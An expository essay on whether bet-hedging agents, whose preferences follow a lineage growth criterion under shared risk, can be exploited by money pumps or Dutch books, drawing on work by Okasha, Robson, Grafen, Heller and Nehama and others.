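# Whether bet-hedging agents can be exploited by money pumps or Dutch books

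## What bet-hedging is and what would count as exploiting it

Bet-hedging organisms cope with unpredictable conditions by accepting fewer offspring on average, or by splitting their offspring among several ways of living, so that one bad year does limited harm to their descendants. Some plants, for example, leave part of their seed dormant in the ground through a good season. The same reasoning applies to any policy that many copies follow at once, whether the copies are animals or running instances of one AI system.

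Bet-hedging preferences can conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Philosophers and economists often defend that theory by arguing that a clever trader could offer anyone who violates it a set of deals that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Whether this argument applies to bet-hedgers depends on what hedging does and which losses count as exploitation.

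### Shared luck and separate luck

*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) describes an animal with two ways to forage. The safe way always brings 5 units of food. The risky way brings 9 units, or only 1 if a predator turns up and the animal has to flee, which happens with probability one half. Both bring 5 units on average. Suppose each unit of food becomes one offspring, offspring inherit their parent's way of foraging exactly, and the population is large. Which type of forager takes over?

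How the risky foragers fare against the safe ones depends on whether they all face the same luck. If each risky forager meets predators independently of the others, then in any year about half of them get 9 and about half get 1. As a group they multiply by about 5, just as the safe foragers do, so neither type gains on the other. This is private risk, which economists call idiosyncratic risk, because each copy of the policy gets its own draw. If predators are instead everywhere in some years and nowhere in others, all the risky foragers get 9 or all get 1. This is correlated risk, which economists call aggregate risk, and the weather is the standard example. Most real risks lie between these two extremes.

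Under correlated risk, safe foragers far outgrow risky ones. A typical run of ten years has five good years and five bad ones. Over that run, a risky lineage (all the copies of one policy, counted together) that starts from a single forager multiplies by 9 five times and by 1 five times, which gives 9⁵ = 59,049 animals. A safe lineage multiplies by 5 ten times, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, about 165 times as many. The yearly multipliers sum to 50 for both lineages, but growth depends on their product because offspring have offspring of their own. The geometric mean is the steady yearly multiplier that would produce the same final number. It is 3 for the risky lineage and 5 for the safe one.

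Over all possible ten-year histories, the risky lineage has the same average final size as the safe one, 9,765,625. But more than a third of that average comes from a single history, the one with ten good years in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance and ends with about 3.5 billion animals. The risky lineage finishes ahead of the safe one only if at least eight of the ten years are good, which happens in about 5.5% of histories. Okasha offers the typical run as a heuristic and relies on limit results in the biological literature for the proof. Those results also show that the safe type takes over as the years go on.

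Each risky forager has an even chance of 9 or 1 in both cases. The cases differ in whether its relatives share its luck, which matters because selection acts on the lineage as a whole. The growth criterion generalizes this by ranking policies by the average, over shared conditions, of the logarithm of the lineage's mean payoff in each condition.

### Safer acts and mixtures of acts

Here bet-hedging means giving up average payoff, or randomising among acts, to reduce the lineage's exposure to correlated risk. Biologists define the term differently. Yasui (2022) gives the traditional definition as a trade-off between a genotype's average fitness and the variance of that average across generations. Under the strict definition in Starrfelt and Kokko's *Bet-hedging* (2012), a hedger must accept a lower average in exchange for lower variance, while Okasha notes that some authors use the word only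 for randomising. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) criticises both the orthodox definition and a looser one that Yasui had proposed. The disagreement matters little here. Okasha's safe forager doesn't hedge in the strict sense, because a certain 5 has the same average as the risky forager's 9 or 1. It would hedge if the certain yield were 4. The lineage would then give up a fifth of its average payoff, but after ten typical years it would still have about 18 times as many members as the risky one.

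Hedging comes in two forms, and Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate both with an annual plant in a climate where wet and dry years are equally likely. One genotype does well in dry years and another in wet years. A third, the generalist, uses conservative hedging, the choice of a safer act, and does tolerably in both. The fourth uses diversified hedging. Each of its seeds has a 44% chance of growing into the dry-year form, whatever the weather, and otherwise grows into the wet-year form.

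| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Randomiser | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the worst average of the four but still displaces both specialists. The randomiser displaces the other three. It never has a disastrous year, because some of its seeds always suit the weather. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the generalist's and randomiser's forms of bet-hedging as two ends of a continuum.

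The examples from here on use simpler numbers. Act A yields 4 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year. Act B yields 1 in a wet year and 4 in a dry year. Act S yields 2.5 in both. Wet and dry years are equally likely, so all three acts average 2.5. A lineage can grow at the same rate in wet and dry years by choosing S. It can also do this by having each copy toss its own coin to choose between A and B. About half the copies then get 4 and half get 1 in every year, so the lineage multiplies by about 2.5. The coins have to be private, meaning that each copy tosses separately. If all copies follow one shared coin, they all do the same act, so they all get 4 or all get 1.

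Stearns (2000) calculates the exposed lineage's growth in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*. If yearly output alternates between 1 and 4, one founder has 64 descendants after six generations. Choosing S or tossing private coins gives about 244.

Spreading risk helps much less when each individual's risk is already independent of everyone else's. Starrfelt and Kokko consider a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or split them between two, where each nest floods independently with probability one half. She expects one survivor either way, but using two nests makes her own result less variable. A large lineage already averages over thousands of independent floods, so selection may disfavor using a second nest if doing so lowers her expected fitness even very slightly.

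### Expected utility theory and Independence

Under expected utility theory, an agent assigns every final outcome a number, called its utility. It values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results, and it prefers the gamble with the larger sum. Disliking risk does not in itself violate the theory. Okasha retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who chooses one copy of a book for certain over a coin toss for three copies or none. The toss yields 1.5 copies on average, but he has no use for duplicates, so three copies have about the same utility for him as one. He can therefore turn down the toss and still maximise expected utility.

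The theory follows from a few axioms, of which Independence matters most here. Under Independence, mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a ticket that gives tea on heads and water on tails to one that gives coffee on heads and water on tails. Both tickets give water on tails, so your choice should depend only on what you get on heads, where you prefer tea.

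Independence is more demanding when the outcomes are sums of money. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she risks getting nothing either way. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, so Independence forbids her to reverse her preference. Many people have preferences like hers. The economist Maurice Allais attacked the axiom on such grounds in 1952, and experimenters have since found violations in rats as well as in people. Okasha argues that selection can also produce violations when correlated and private risk occur together, at least in creatures that care about their own number of offspring.

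### A sure loss and an insurance premium

The usual reply to people like Allais is that their preferences would cost them money. Gustafsson opens with an example in which a dean has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. Her preferences therefore form a cycle. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, from full to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again.

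A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, through which it pays for something it could have kept for free. Such a loss counts against the agent's preferences only if the agent knows in advance which offers are coming, since a rational agent can also lose to a trader who knows more than it does.

Similarly, a Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. Suppose the statement is that next year will be wet. Considering each ticket alone, the agent willingly pays 51 cents for one worth $1 if the year is wet and 51 cents for another worth $1 if it isn't. The two tickets cost $1.02 and together pay exactly $1, so the agent loses 2 cents either way.

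The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a "sure loss" is sure only if the agent actually places the bets, and an agent can always decline to bet. So the argument, if it succeeds, establishes that the agent is vulnerable. It doesn't establish how often anyone would meet a trader able to exploit that vulnerability.

Paying for insurance is different from falling for a money pump or a Dutch book, though they are easy to confuse in bet-hedgers. Stearns quotes an example that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. A merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles to St. Petersburg in a season when 5 ships in 100 sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles and his average loss without it is 500, so the insurer gains 300 rubles from him on average. Bernoulli compares the geometric means of the merchant's possible fortunes and concludes that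 he should still buy the policy if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. Buying it leaves him 800 rubles worse off if the ship arrives and 9,200 rubles better off if it sinks.

The test for exploitation is that last comparison, between the agent's result and what it could have had for free, made separately for each way the world might turn out. The academic and the holder of the two weather tickets are behind in every case, while the merchant is behind in one case and far ahead in the other. A forager that takes 4 units for certain over a gamble on 9 or 1 is like the merchant, because it ends up with 5 fewer units in a good year and 3 more in a bad one. What it gives up on average is a premium. A premium can be too high for the protection it provides, which makes it a bad bargain but not a sure loss.

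### Three ways of facing a series of offers

What a trader can extract also depends on how the agent handles a series of choices. A naive agent ignores its future choices and takes each offer as it comes; facing the dean, it pays the $60. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. It sees that the associate contract would only tempt it into buying back the full professorship, so it stops after the first swap, holding a contract it prefers to the original. A resolute agent settles on a plan at the start and keeps to it, even when a later offer looks better. (Gustafsson's word for the first of these is "myopic". He uses "naive" for an agent that picks the best overall plan without asking whether it will stick to it.)

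Naive and sophisticated agents both judge each choice only by what can still happen to the chooser, ignoring the earlier plan and other branches. The literature calls this consequentialism; a plainer name is fresh evaluation. An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it judged best earlier. If an agent violates Independence, fresh evaluation can lead it to abandon that plan. Foresight alone may not protect it from exploitation. *Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that works even on agents who look ahead, provided the exploiter is persistent, and then questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

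Selection favors the policy that leaves the most copies after many years of shared conditions. Could a trader still use a few well-chosen offers to exploit a single agent that follows this policy?

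## How selection under shared risk shapes preferences

To find offers that a bet-hedging agent would accept, a trader needs to know how it ranks gambles. Its ranking comes from how many copies each policy leaves after many years.

### Deriving the growth criterion

Suppose every copy in a large lineage lives for one year, reproduces at the end of it and passes on its policy exactly. In any given year, all copies face the same condition, such as wet or dry weather. Condition s has probability p(s) each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. Let m(s) be the average number of offspring per copy in a year with condition s.

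Private differences in luck cancel out in a large lineage, so it multiplies by almost exactly m(s) in such a year. After T years, a lineage that began with N₀ copies has

N(T) = N₀ × m(s₁) × m(s₂) × … × m(s_T)

copies, where s₁ is the condition in year one, s₂ the condition in year two, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T gives the lineage's average growth rate so far:

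(1/T) ln [N(T)/N₀] = (1/T) [ln m(s₁) + ln m(s₂) + … + ln m(s_T)]

The right-hand side is an average of T independent draws. By the law of large numbers, it approaches its expected value as the years go on, with probability one. That limit is the growth criterion:

V = Σ p(s) ln m(s)

The sum runs over all the conditions. The lineage's long-run growth factor per year is e^V, the geometric mean of its yearly multipliers.

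If one lineage has a higher V than another, the ratio of its size to the other's eventually grows without limit. A gap of 0.01 in V, or about one percent a year, multiplies that ratio by about 22,000 over a typical thousand years.

Private risk affects V only through the average m(s), inside the logarithm, so it doesn't slow growth. Correlated risk makes m(s) vary between conditions, which lowers V. The logarithm rises more slowly at higher values, so good years add less to V than equally bad years take away.

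Several people reached this result in different ways. In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2023) credit Lewontin and Cohen (1969) with showing that a lineage grows at the arithmetic mean under private risk and at the geometric mean under correlated risk. Cooper and Kaplan (1982) argued that selection could favor organisms that in effect flip coins. McNamara (1995) treated the result rigorously for any set of acts and conditions. In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) turned it into a theory of preferences over gambles and showed that these preferences conflict with expected utility theory.

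Some of the assumptions matter less than they might seem to. For example, the years needn't be independent. Robson and Robalino (2025) point out in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that the weather could follow a Markov chain, in which this year's condition affects the chances of next year's. The long-run frequency of each condition then replaces p(s). Faithful copying and shared conditions matter more, and it is far from obvious that AI training provides both.

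### What a private coin is worth

For act A, which yields 4 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, V = ½ ln 4 + ½ ln 1 = ln 2. A lineage that always chooses A therefore doubles each year in the long run, even though its copies average 2.5 offspring. Act B has the same V because it only swaps the good and bad years.

| Policy | Mean payoff, wet year | Mean payoff, dry year | Growth factor per year |
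|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Always B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Shared coin between A and B | 4 or 1 | 4 or 1 | 2 |
| Private coin between A and B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always S | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The lineage does as well as it would with S if each copy flips its own coin, but no better than with either act alone if all copies follow one shared flip. Each copy has an even chance of 4 or 1 either way, so the two cases look identical from its point of view.

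The private coin doesn't have to be fair to help. If each copy chooses A with probability q, the lineage's mean payoff is 1 + 3q in a wet year and 4 − 3q in a dry one. The lineage's growth factor is the square root of their product, √(4 + 9q − 9q²). At q = ¼ the growth factor is 2.38, about three quarters of the way from 2 to the maximum of 2.5.

A lineage could give up a fifth of every payoff in exchange for private coins and still grow as fast as one that follows a shared coin, since four fifths of 2.5 is 2. A trader who controlled access to private coins could therefore take up to a fifth of every payoff without leaving the lineage worse off than it was with a shared coin.

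A lineage can grow by mixing two options even if it wouldn't grow by using either one alone. Heller and Nehama consider a choice between one offspring for certain and an even chance of 4 or 0.25, with the same outcome for everyone who gambles. If every member plays safe, the lineage stays the same size. If every member gambles, it also stays the same size in the long run, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. If half the members do each, the lineage multiplies by 2.5 in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, for a long-run growth factor of 1.25.

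Randomising can also reduce the average payoff. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, describe a climate in which 80% of years are sunny and 20% are rainy. One act yields 3 offspring in sun and none in rain, and the other yields none in sun and 3 in rain. A copy that always chooses the sun act averages 2.4 offspring, but a lineage of such copies dies out in the first rainy year. The fastest-growing lineage chooses the sun act 80% of the time, matching the probability of sun. Its copies average only 2.04 offspring, and it shrinks to 60% of its size in each rainy year, but in the long run it multiplies by about 1.82 a year. If each copy's weather were independent of the others', always choosing the sun act would be best.

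Hedging with a private coin is useful only when copies have to act before they know which condition they face. Robson and Robalino show that if copies can see a reliable signal of the coming condition, the type that responds to it outgrows any type that doesn't. With a perfect forecast, every copy in the running example would choose A before a wet year and B before a dry one, and the lineage would multiply by 4 every year.

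### How the choice looks to a single copy

In the climate that Zhang and colleagues describe, a copy that maximised its own average number of offspring would always choose the sun act instead of tossing the coin. So why should it follow a policy under which one copy in five chooses the rain act?

Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, answers by changing what each copy maximises. An offspring matters to the future in proportion to the share of the population it makes up. One extra offspring in a population of ten is a gain of 10%, while a thousand extra in a population of a million is a gain of only 0.1%. Offspring are therefore worth more in conditions where everyone else has few. If the lineage makes up nearly the whole population, a copy should value an act that yields x(s) offspring in condition s at

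Σ p(s) × x(s) / m(s)

where m(s) is again the lineage's mean payoff in that condition. The copy takes an ordinary average, but it first weights each condition by one over the lineage's mean payoff there.

This gives the same policy as the growth criterion. Suppose a small fraction ε of the copies switches to an act that yields x(s). The lineage's mean payoff in condition s then changes by ε × (x(s) − m(s)), and V changes by approximately ε × [Σ p(s) x(s)/m(s) − 1]. The sum is the act's weighted value, so the switch speeds up growth if that value is above 1 and slows it if the value is below 1. At the best policy, no available act has a weighted value above 1. McNamara proved that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary, provided that selection can act on all random mixtures of the available policies.

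Suppose every copy in the running example chooses A. The weights are then ¼ for wet years and 1 for dry years, so A is worth 1, S about 1.56, and B 2.125. B is worth the most because it does well in the years when everyone else does badly, so a copy gains by switching to it. As more copies switch, B's advantage shrinks. Once half of them choose B, the lineage's mean payoff is 2.5 in both conditions, and A, B and S are all worth 1. Each copy is then indifferent among them and loses nothing by choosing with a coin flip.

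The same weights explain why a copy might choose the rain act, even though it averages only 0.6 offspring against 2.4 for the sun act. At the best mixture, the lineage's mean payoff is 2.4 in sunny years and 0.6 in rainy ones, so the sun act is worth 0.8 × 3/2.4 = 1 and the rain act is worth 0.2 × 3/0.6 = 1. Cooper and Kaplan had called this behavior altruistic, because some copies seem to give up their own reproduction for the good of the lineage. Grafen replies that no copy gives up anything once we measure success relative to the population. A copy that chooses the rain act has a small chance of success, but its success is worth proportionately more because the lineage's mean payoff is lower in rainy years.

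The two accounts lead to the same choices and differ only in how they describe the copies. The description still matters for exploitation, because a copy that cared about its own absolute number of offspring would want to ignore the coin whenever it pointed to the rain act, and would need some kind of commitment to prevent this. A copy that used Grafen's weights would not be tempted to ignore the coin.

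Grafen also concludes that variation in an individual's own results is irrelevant. He compares mothers who always divide their effort equally between offspring suited to wet years and offspring suited to dry years with mothers who each toss a private coin to decide which kind to favor. The coin-tossers have more variable results, but selection is neutral between the two types. The same holds for private coins and act S in the running example. On this view, a successful lineage hedges its bets, but none of its members has bet-hedging as a goal.

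The value of a bet on the weather can depend on how many copies take it, because the weights depend on what the other copies do. A single copy can treat the weights as fixed, but if every copy accepts the same bet, the lineage's mean payoffs change and so do the weights.

### How selection can produce hedgers

Natural selection can act only through the dispositions of individual copies. It could give every copy the same cautious preferences, make each copy randomize its choices independently, or produce copies with a range of attitudes to risk. These designs lead to different growth rates, and a trader would face different kinds of agent under each.

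Under the simplest design, each copy judges correlated risks by the average logarithm of its payoff and private risks by its average payoff. Under this logarithmic utility, A is worth 2, its growth factor. Heller and Nehama show that this is the best disposition available if every copy must have the same preferences and choose deterministically. But identical copies make the same choice, so they will all choose S if it is available. If the only options are A and B, the copies are indifferent, and they will all choose the same one and have a growth factor of 2 unless something makes them break the tie differently.

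The lineage can reach the highest possible growth rate if each copy has a built-in private coin and randomises with whatever probability suits the options in front of it. This design is more demanding because each copy must adjust its coin to the options, using a fair coin for A and B and an 80% coin for the sunny climate. Heller and Nehama note that it also produces a preference that expected utility theory rules out, in which the copy is indifferent between A and B but strictly prefers a coin toss between them to either one.

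Heller and Nehama instead propose a mixed population, in which copies differ in how much they dislike correlated risk. The bolder copies take gambles that the more cautious ones refuse, so the lineage spreads its risk without any individual choosing at random. A single genotype can produce the whole range of attitudes to risk, much as people with the same gene can show its effects to different degrees.

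Heller and Nehama measure this dislike with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure in economics. An agent with coefficient 0 values a gamble at its ordinary average, and an agent with coefficient 1 has logarithmic utility. An agent with coefficient 2 values a gamble at its harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to bad outcomes. These three agents value A at 2.5, 2 and 1.6. In the approximate version of their proposal, Heller and Nehama spread the coefficients evenly between 0 and 2.

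Suppose each copy chooses between A and a sure 2.25. An agent with coefficient ½ has utility equal to the square root of its payoff, so it values A at the square of the average of √4 and √1, which is 1.5² = 2.25, and is indifferent. Every copy with a lower coefficient takes the gamble. In an evenly spread population, a quarter of the copies do so, close to the growth-maximizing share of just under 26%. The mixed population therefore grows by a factor of about 2.28 a year, almost exactly the maximum. If every copy had logarithmic utility, they would all take the sure 2.25.

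Heller and Nehama tested the designs more generally by simulating 10.7 million random choices between a sure payoff and a gamble with two outcomes. A population that always took the sure payoff fell 29.8% short of the highest possible growth factor, and a risk-neutral population fell 7.7% short. The shortfall was 2.1% with logarithmic utility and 0.14% for the evenly spread population. Heller and Nehama suggest that eliminating the last 0.14% may not be worth the extra brainpower that exact randomising would take, but this is a conjecture that they do not model formally.

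Their result covers only choices between a safe option and a risky one, so it does not cover the choice between A and B in the running example, which give each copy the same odds of the same payoffs. Every member of the mixed population is indifferent between A and B, however bold or cautious it is, so differences in risk aversion cannot split the lineage between the two acts. Something else, such as a private coin flip, has to break the ties.

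For a trader, the designs differ mainly in whether a single copy violates expected utility theory. A copy with a private coin does, because it prefers a mixture of options to each option in the mixture, so the trader can try to exploit that copy alone. In the evenly spread population, each member follows the theory when choosing among correlated risks, so the trader would have to try to exploit the differences between members.

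### When shared risk does no extra harm

The derivation assumes that all the copies reproduce together once a year. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), Robatto and Szentes examined what happens when births and deaths occur continuously. Suppose a population grows at rate r₁ under one condition and r₂ under another, and each condition holds half the time. After a long time T, its size has been multiplied by about e^(r₁T/2 + r₂T/2). The long-run growth rate is the average of r₁ and r₂, so correlated risk carries no penalty. The penalty in the yearly model arises because a whole year's results come at once and the logarithm compresses the large ones. If growth comes in tiny steps, the logarithm is nearly linear over the small proportional change in each step.

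Sudden disasters restore the penalty for shared risk even in continuous time. Robson and Robalino describe a hypothetical catastrophe that strikes with probability 1% a year and leaves only 3% of the population alive. It adds at most one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death, but it lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points. If individuals faced the same risk of death independently, it would lower the growth rate by only about one point.

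Robatto and Szentes assume that birth and death rates are the same at every age. Robson and Samuelson (2019) found that when these rates vary with age, correlated and private risks generally have different effects, and private risk usually but not always does less harm. If individuals all reproduce at one particular age, the continuous model gives essentially the same results as the yearly one. A realistic delay between birth and first reproduction has a roughly similar effect.

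Some kinds of shared luck even speed up growth. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) considers risk that is specific to a family and tends to pass from parent to offspring. In an extreme case, half the founders of a lineage yield 4 offspring a year, the other half yield 1, and each founder's descendants permanently inherit its rate. The lucky families soon make up almost the entire lineage, which then multiplies by nearly 4 a year. Selection therefore penalises correlated risk that hits the whole lineage at the same time, but not every correlation between copies.

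### Evidence from people

Since the theory gives different answers under different assumptions, Robson and Robalino argue that the main question is which model comes closest to how people behave. They report an experiment in which Oprea and Robalino (2024) tested whether people avoid a risk more when they share it with others.

Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. If it missed the stack, the subject earned a fixed amount per box, and if it hit, she earned nothing. A taller stack therefore offered more money but a greater chance of losing it all. Someone who cared only about average earnings would stack 25 boxes. Every subject did this task alone and also did one of three social versions:

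- In LEAD, her choice set the height of her own stack and those of 30 other people, and the same laser fired at all of them. Either everyone earned the same amount or everyone earned nothing.
- In POS, she chose only her own stack, but she could see the stacks of 30 others who faced the same laser. Her earnings tended to rise and fall with theirs.
- In NEG, her stack hung from the ceiling while the others stood on the floor, so she tended to win when they lost.

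For any stack height, the subject's own chances were the same in every version. If she cared only about her own earnings, she should have chosen the same height each time.

When alone, subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average, so they were already somewhat cautious. This is little evidence about the effect of correlated risk, because caution can have another source. Okasha points out that selection can favor cautious foragers just because each extra unit of food brings fewer extra offspring, and a similar preference about money would make people cautious in every version of the task. To test the theory, we need to know whether subjects became more cautious when they shared the risk.

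Subjects took less risk in LEAD and POS, where people stood to lose together, than they did alone, and both differences were statistically significant. Unease about gambling with other people's money could explain the result in LEAD, but not in POS, where a subject's choice affected nobody else. Subjects in POS might still have been imitating the stacks they could see, so Oprea and Robalino included NEG, where subjects could also see other people's stacks but did not stand to lose together. Subjects in NEG took slightly more risk than they did alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

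The effect looks small. Robson and Robalino model each subject's attitude to risk by assuming that x dollars are worth x^r to her, where a lower r means more caution. They put r at 0.738 for the task done alone and report a fall of 0.0118 in LEAD. For someone who fitted the formula exactly, this fall would change the number of boxes removed by about a fifth of one box. Robson and Robalino nevertheless compare it to the difference in risk aversion between men and women.

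The experiment also differs from the conditions in the theory. The subjects played for money rather than offspring, and they shared the laser with 30 people who weren't copies of them. Robson and Robalino acknowledge that in a large population, correlation with so few others would have almost no effect on growth. They suggest that people may have evolved a rule of thumb against sharing risks and apply it even in small groups. The results fit that suggestion, but they would also fit a dislike of losing along with everyone else that people acquired in some other way. If people do follow such a rule, they may pay to avoid correlation even when it doesn't threaten their lineage.

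## Which axioms of expected utility fail, and where a trader could get in

The growth criterion assigns every policy a single number, V, so a bet-hedger can compare any two policies, and its preferences can't form a cycle. Its preferences therefore satisfy two of the standard axioms of expected utility theory, completeness and transitivity, and a trader can't exploit it with a money pump that requires cyclic preferences. The axiom that fails most clearly is Independence.

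### Mixing with a private coin

In the running example, a lineage grows faster with S than with A. Under Independence, a fair-coin mixture of S and B should also beat a fair-coin mixture of A and B.

| Act | Growth factor alone | Mixed with B by a shared coin | Mixed with B by private coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.5 | 2.236 | 2.385 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

S still outgrows A when all copies share one coin toss, but not when each copy tosses its own coin. If each copy tosses its own coin to choose between S and B, the lineage averages 1.75 offspring in a wet year and 3.25 in a dry one, for a growth factor of √(1.75 × 3.25), or about 2.385. With A in place of S, the lineage averages 2.5 in both kinds of year, so its growth factor is 2.5.

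The usual argument for Independence assumes that only one part of a mixture happens, so the parts can't affect each other. This assumption fails when thousands of copies each toss their own coin, because the lineage then gets both parts every year. B makes up for A's poor results in dry years, but S has no poor years for B to make up for.

The same point shows up in the formulas. Suppose copies choose act f with probability q and act g otherwise, and the two acts have mean payoffs f(s) and g(s) in condition s. Then

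private coins: V = Σ p(s) ln [q f(s) + (1 − q) g(s)]

shared coin: V = q V(f) + (1 − q) V(g)

Sadowski and Sarver (2024), in *Adaptive Preferences*, derive a general version with private randomising inside the logarithm and shared uncertainty outside it. The shared-coin formula is linear, so if V(f) is greater than V(g), mixing each with a third act h at the same odds adds the same amount, (1 − q) V(h), to both sides. The order can't change, and Independence holds. The private-coin formula doesn't guarantee Independence, because the logarithm of an average can be larger than the average of the logarithms. It is never smaller, so private coins never do worse than a shared coin at the same odds.

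When each agent flips its own coin, mixing in an inferior act can increase a lineage's growth. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, imagines rabbits that face snowy and snowless winters equally often. White rabbits triple in number in snowy winters, dark rabbits double in snowless ones, and otherwise their numbers stay the same. After ten winters, five of each kind, an all-white lineage has multiplied by 243 and an all-dark one by 32, but a lineage in which each rabbit has a one-in-four chance of turning dark has multiplied by 298. The independence axiom rules this out, because it implies that replacing part of an option with something worse always makes the option worse.

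The conflict with expected utility arises only when private and shared risk occur together. Utility can equal the number of offspring if all risk is private, or the logarithm of that number if all risk, including the coins, is shared. Okasha observes that neither utility function works in general when both kinds of risk are present. Acts A, B and S carry only shared risk, and the private coin adds private risk.

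For the axioms to fail, hedging must also have some benefit. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) describes a 1987 paper in which Cooper checked the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage against a biological model with both shared and private risk. The axioms held, but the model assumed that one type had the most expected offspring in every environment. In the running example, an act that yielded 5 offspring in both kinds of year would beat A, B, S and every mixture of them, so tossing a coin to choose between acts would have no benefit.

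### Unknown odds and extinction

Preferences can also conflict with expected utility without a coin toss. Savage's sure-thing principle is the counterpart of Independence for bets on uncertain events. If two bets pay the same amount in some event, the size of that payment shouldn't affect the choice between them.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that tests the principle. An urn contains one black ball and two others, each either red or yellow. Most people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to each, so the reversal violates the principle.

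Sadowski and Sarver show that the growth criterion produces it. Suppose each copy draws its own ball from an urn, and all the urns have the same unknown contents. A winning copy leaves one offspring and a losing copy leaves none. Each urn holds two, one or no red balls, with equal probability. A bet on black always succeeds for a third of the copies. A bet on red succeeds for two thirds, one third or none of them, and in the last case the lineage dies out. A bet on "red or yellow" always succeeds for two thirds. A bet on "black or yellow" succeeds for one third, two thirds or all, with a geometric mean of 0.61, which is below two thirds. If each copy's urn were filled independently, both reversals would disappear and the bets in each pair would tie. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether it believes the urns are alike, which it can't learn from its own ball.

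A different axiom, continuity, fails when extinction is possible. Continuity requires that if you prefer a good option to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, then you still prefer the good option to the middling one when the good option comes with a small enough chance of the terrible one. But because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, any shared chance, however small, of a year in which the whole lineage leaves no offspring makes V minus infinity.

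Robson illustrates the problem with squirrels from a model by Bergstrom (1997). A squirrel survives the autumn with probability ¾ if it gathers enough nuts for a short winter, but only ½ if it gathers enough for a long one. If one winter in a hundred is long, a squirrel that prepares for a short one has a much better chance of surviving the year. But a lineage that always does so will die out in its first long winter. The best policy is for each squirrel to prepare for a long winter with probability 3%. Before births, this lineage shrinks to about 71% of its size per year (as a geometric mean), compared with 50% for a lineage that always prepares for a long winter.

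When each squirrel flips its own coin, an intolerable shared risk becomes a modest loss. Continuity thus fails for shared risks of extinction but holds for private ones, the reverse of the pattern for Independence. The agent would therefore pay nearly anything to remove the last trace of a shared risk of extinction. A trader could charge it a very high insurance premium, but this would not be a sure loss.

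### Choosing a gamble with worse odds

Robson's 1996 paper shows that the growth criterion can favor a stochastically dominated gamble. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of having n or more offspring for every n, and a better chance for some n. Of the results here, this one looks most like plain irrationality, because an agent that simply wants more offspring seems to have no reason to choose the dominated gamble.

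Suppose a private gamble gives each copy 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability. A shared gamble gives every copy 1.5 in bad years and 9.5 in good ones, also with equal probability. To a single copy, the shared gamble is the private one with half an offspring added to both outcomes. But the private gamble is worth (1 + 9)/2 = 5 to the lineage, while the shared one is worth √(1.5 × 9.5), or about 3.77. The added amount would have to be about 1.4 offspring, instead of half, for the criterion to rank the shared gamble as high as the private one.

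In Robson's example, as Okasha presents it, a private gamble on 1 or 8.5 beats a shared gamble on 1 or 9, by 4.75 to 3. The private gamble would still beat the shared one if its top prize were only 5.1. Okasha notes that respect for stochastic dominance follows from Independence, so this is another violation of Independence.

An agent can choose a stochastically dominated gamble without accepting a sure loss, because stochastic dominance compares only the odds of each payoff and ignores when the payoffs arrive. A copy that takes the private gamble, which pays 1 or 9, sometimes gets 9 in a bad year, when the shared gamble would have paid 1.5. The lineage averages 5 per copy every year, instead of 1.5 in bad years and 9.5 in good ones. This is insurance by the test that separated the insured merchant from the exploited academic. A policy that gave every copy less in every possible case would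 lower the lineage's mean payoff in every condition, so the growth criterion would rank it lower.

### Whether expected utility theory really fails

Selection can favor animals that bet on one event while knowing that another is more likely, as the copies that choose the rain act do. In *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989), Cooper suggested that the classical theory of rationality might therefore be incorrect, or at least incomplete, and that evolutionary theory could supply a more general one.

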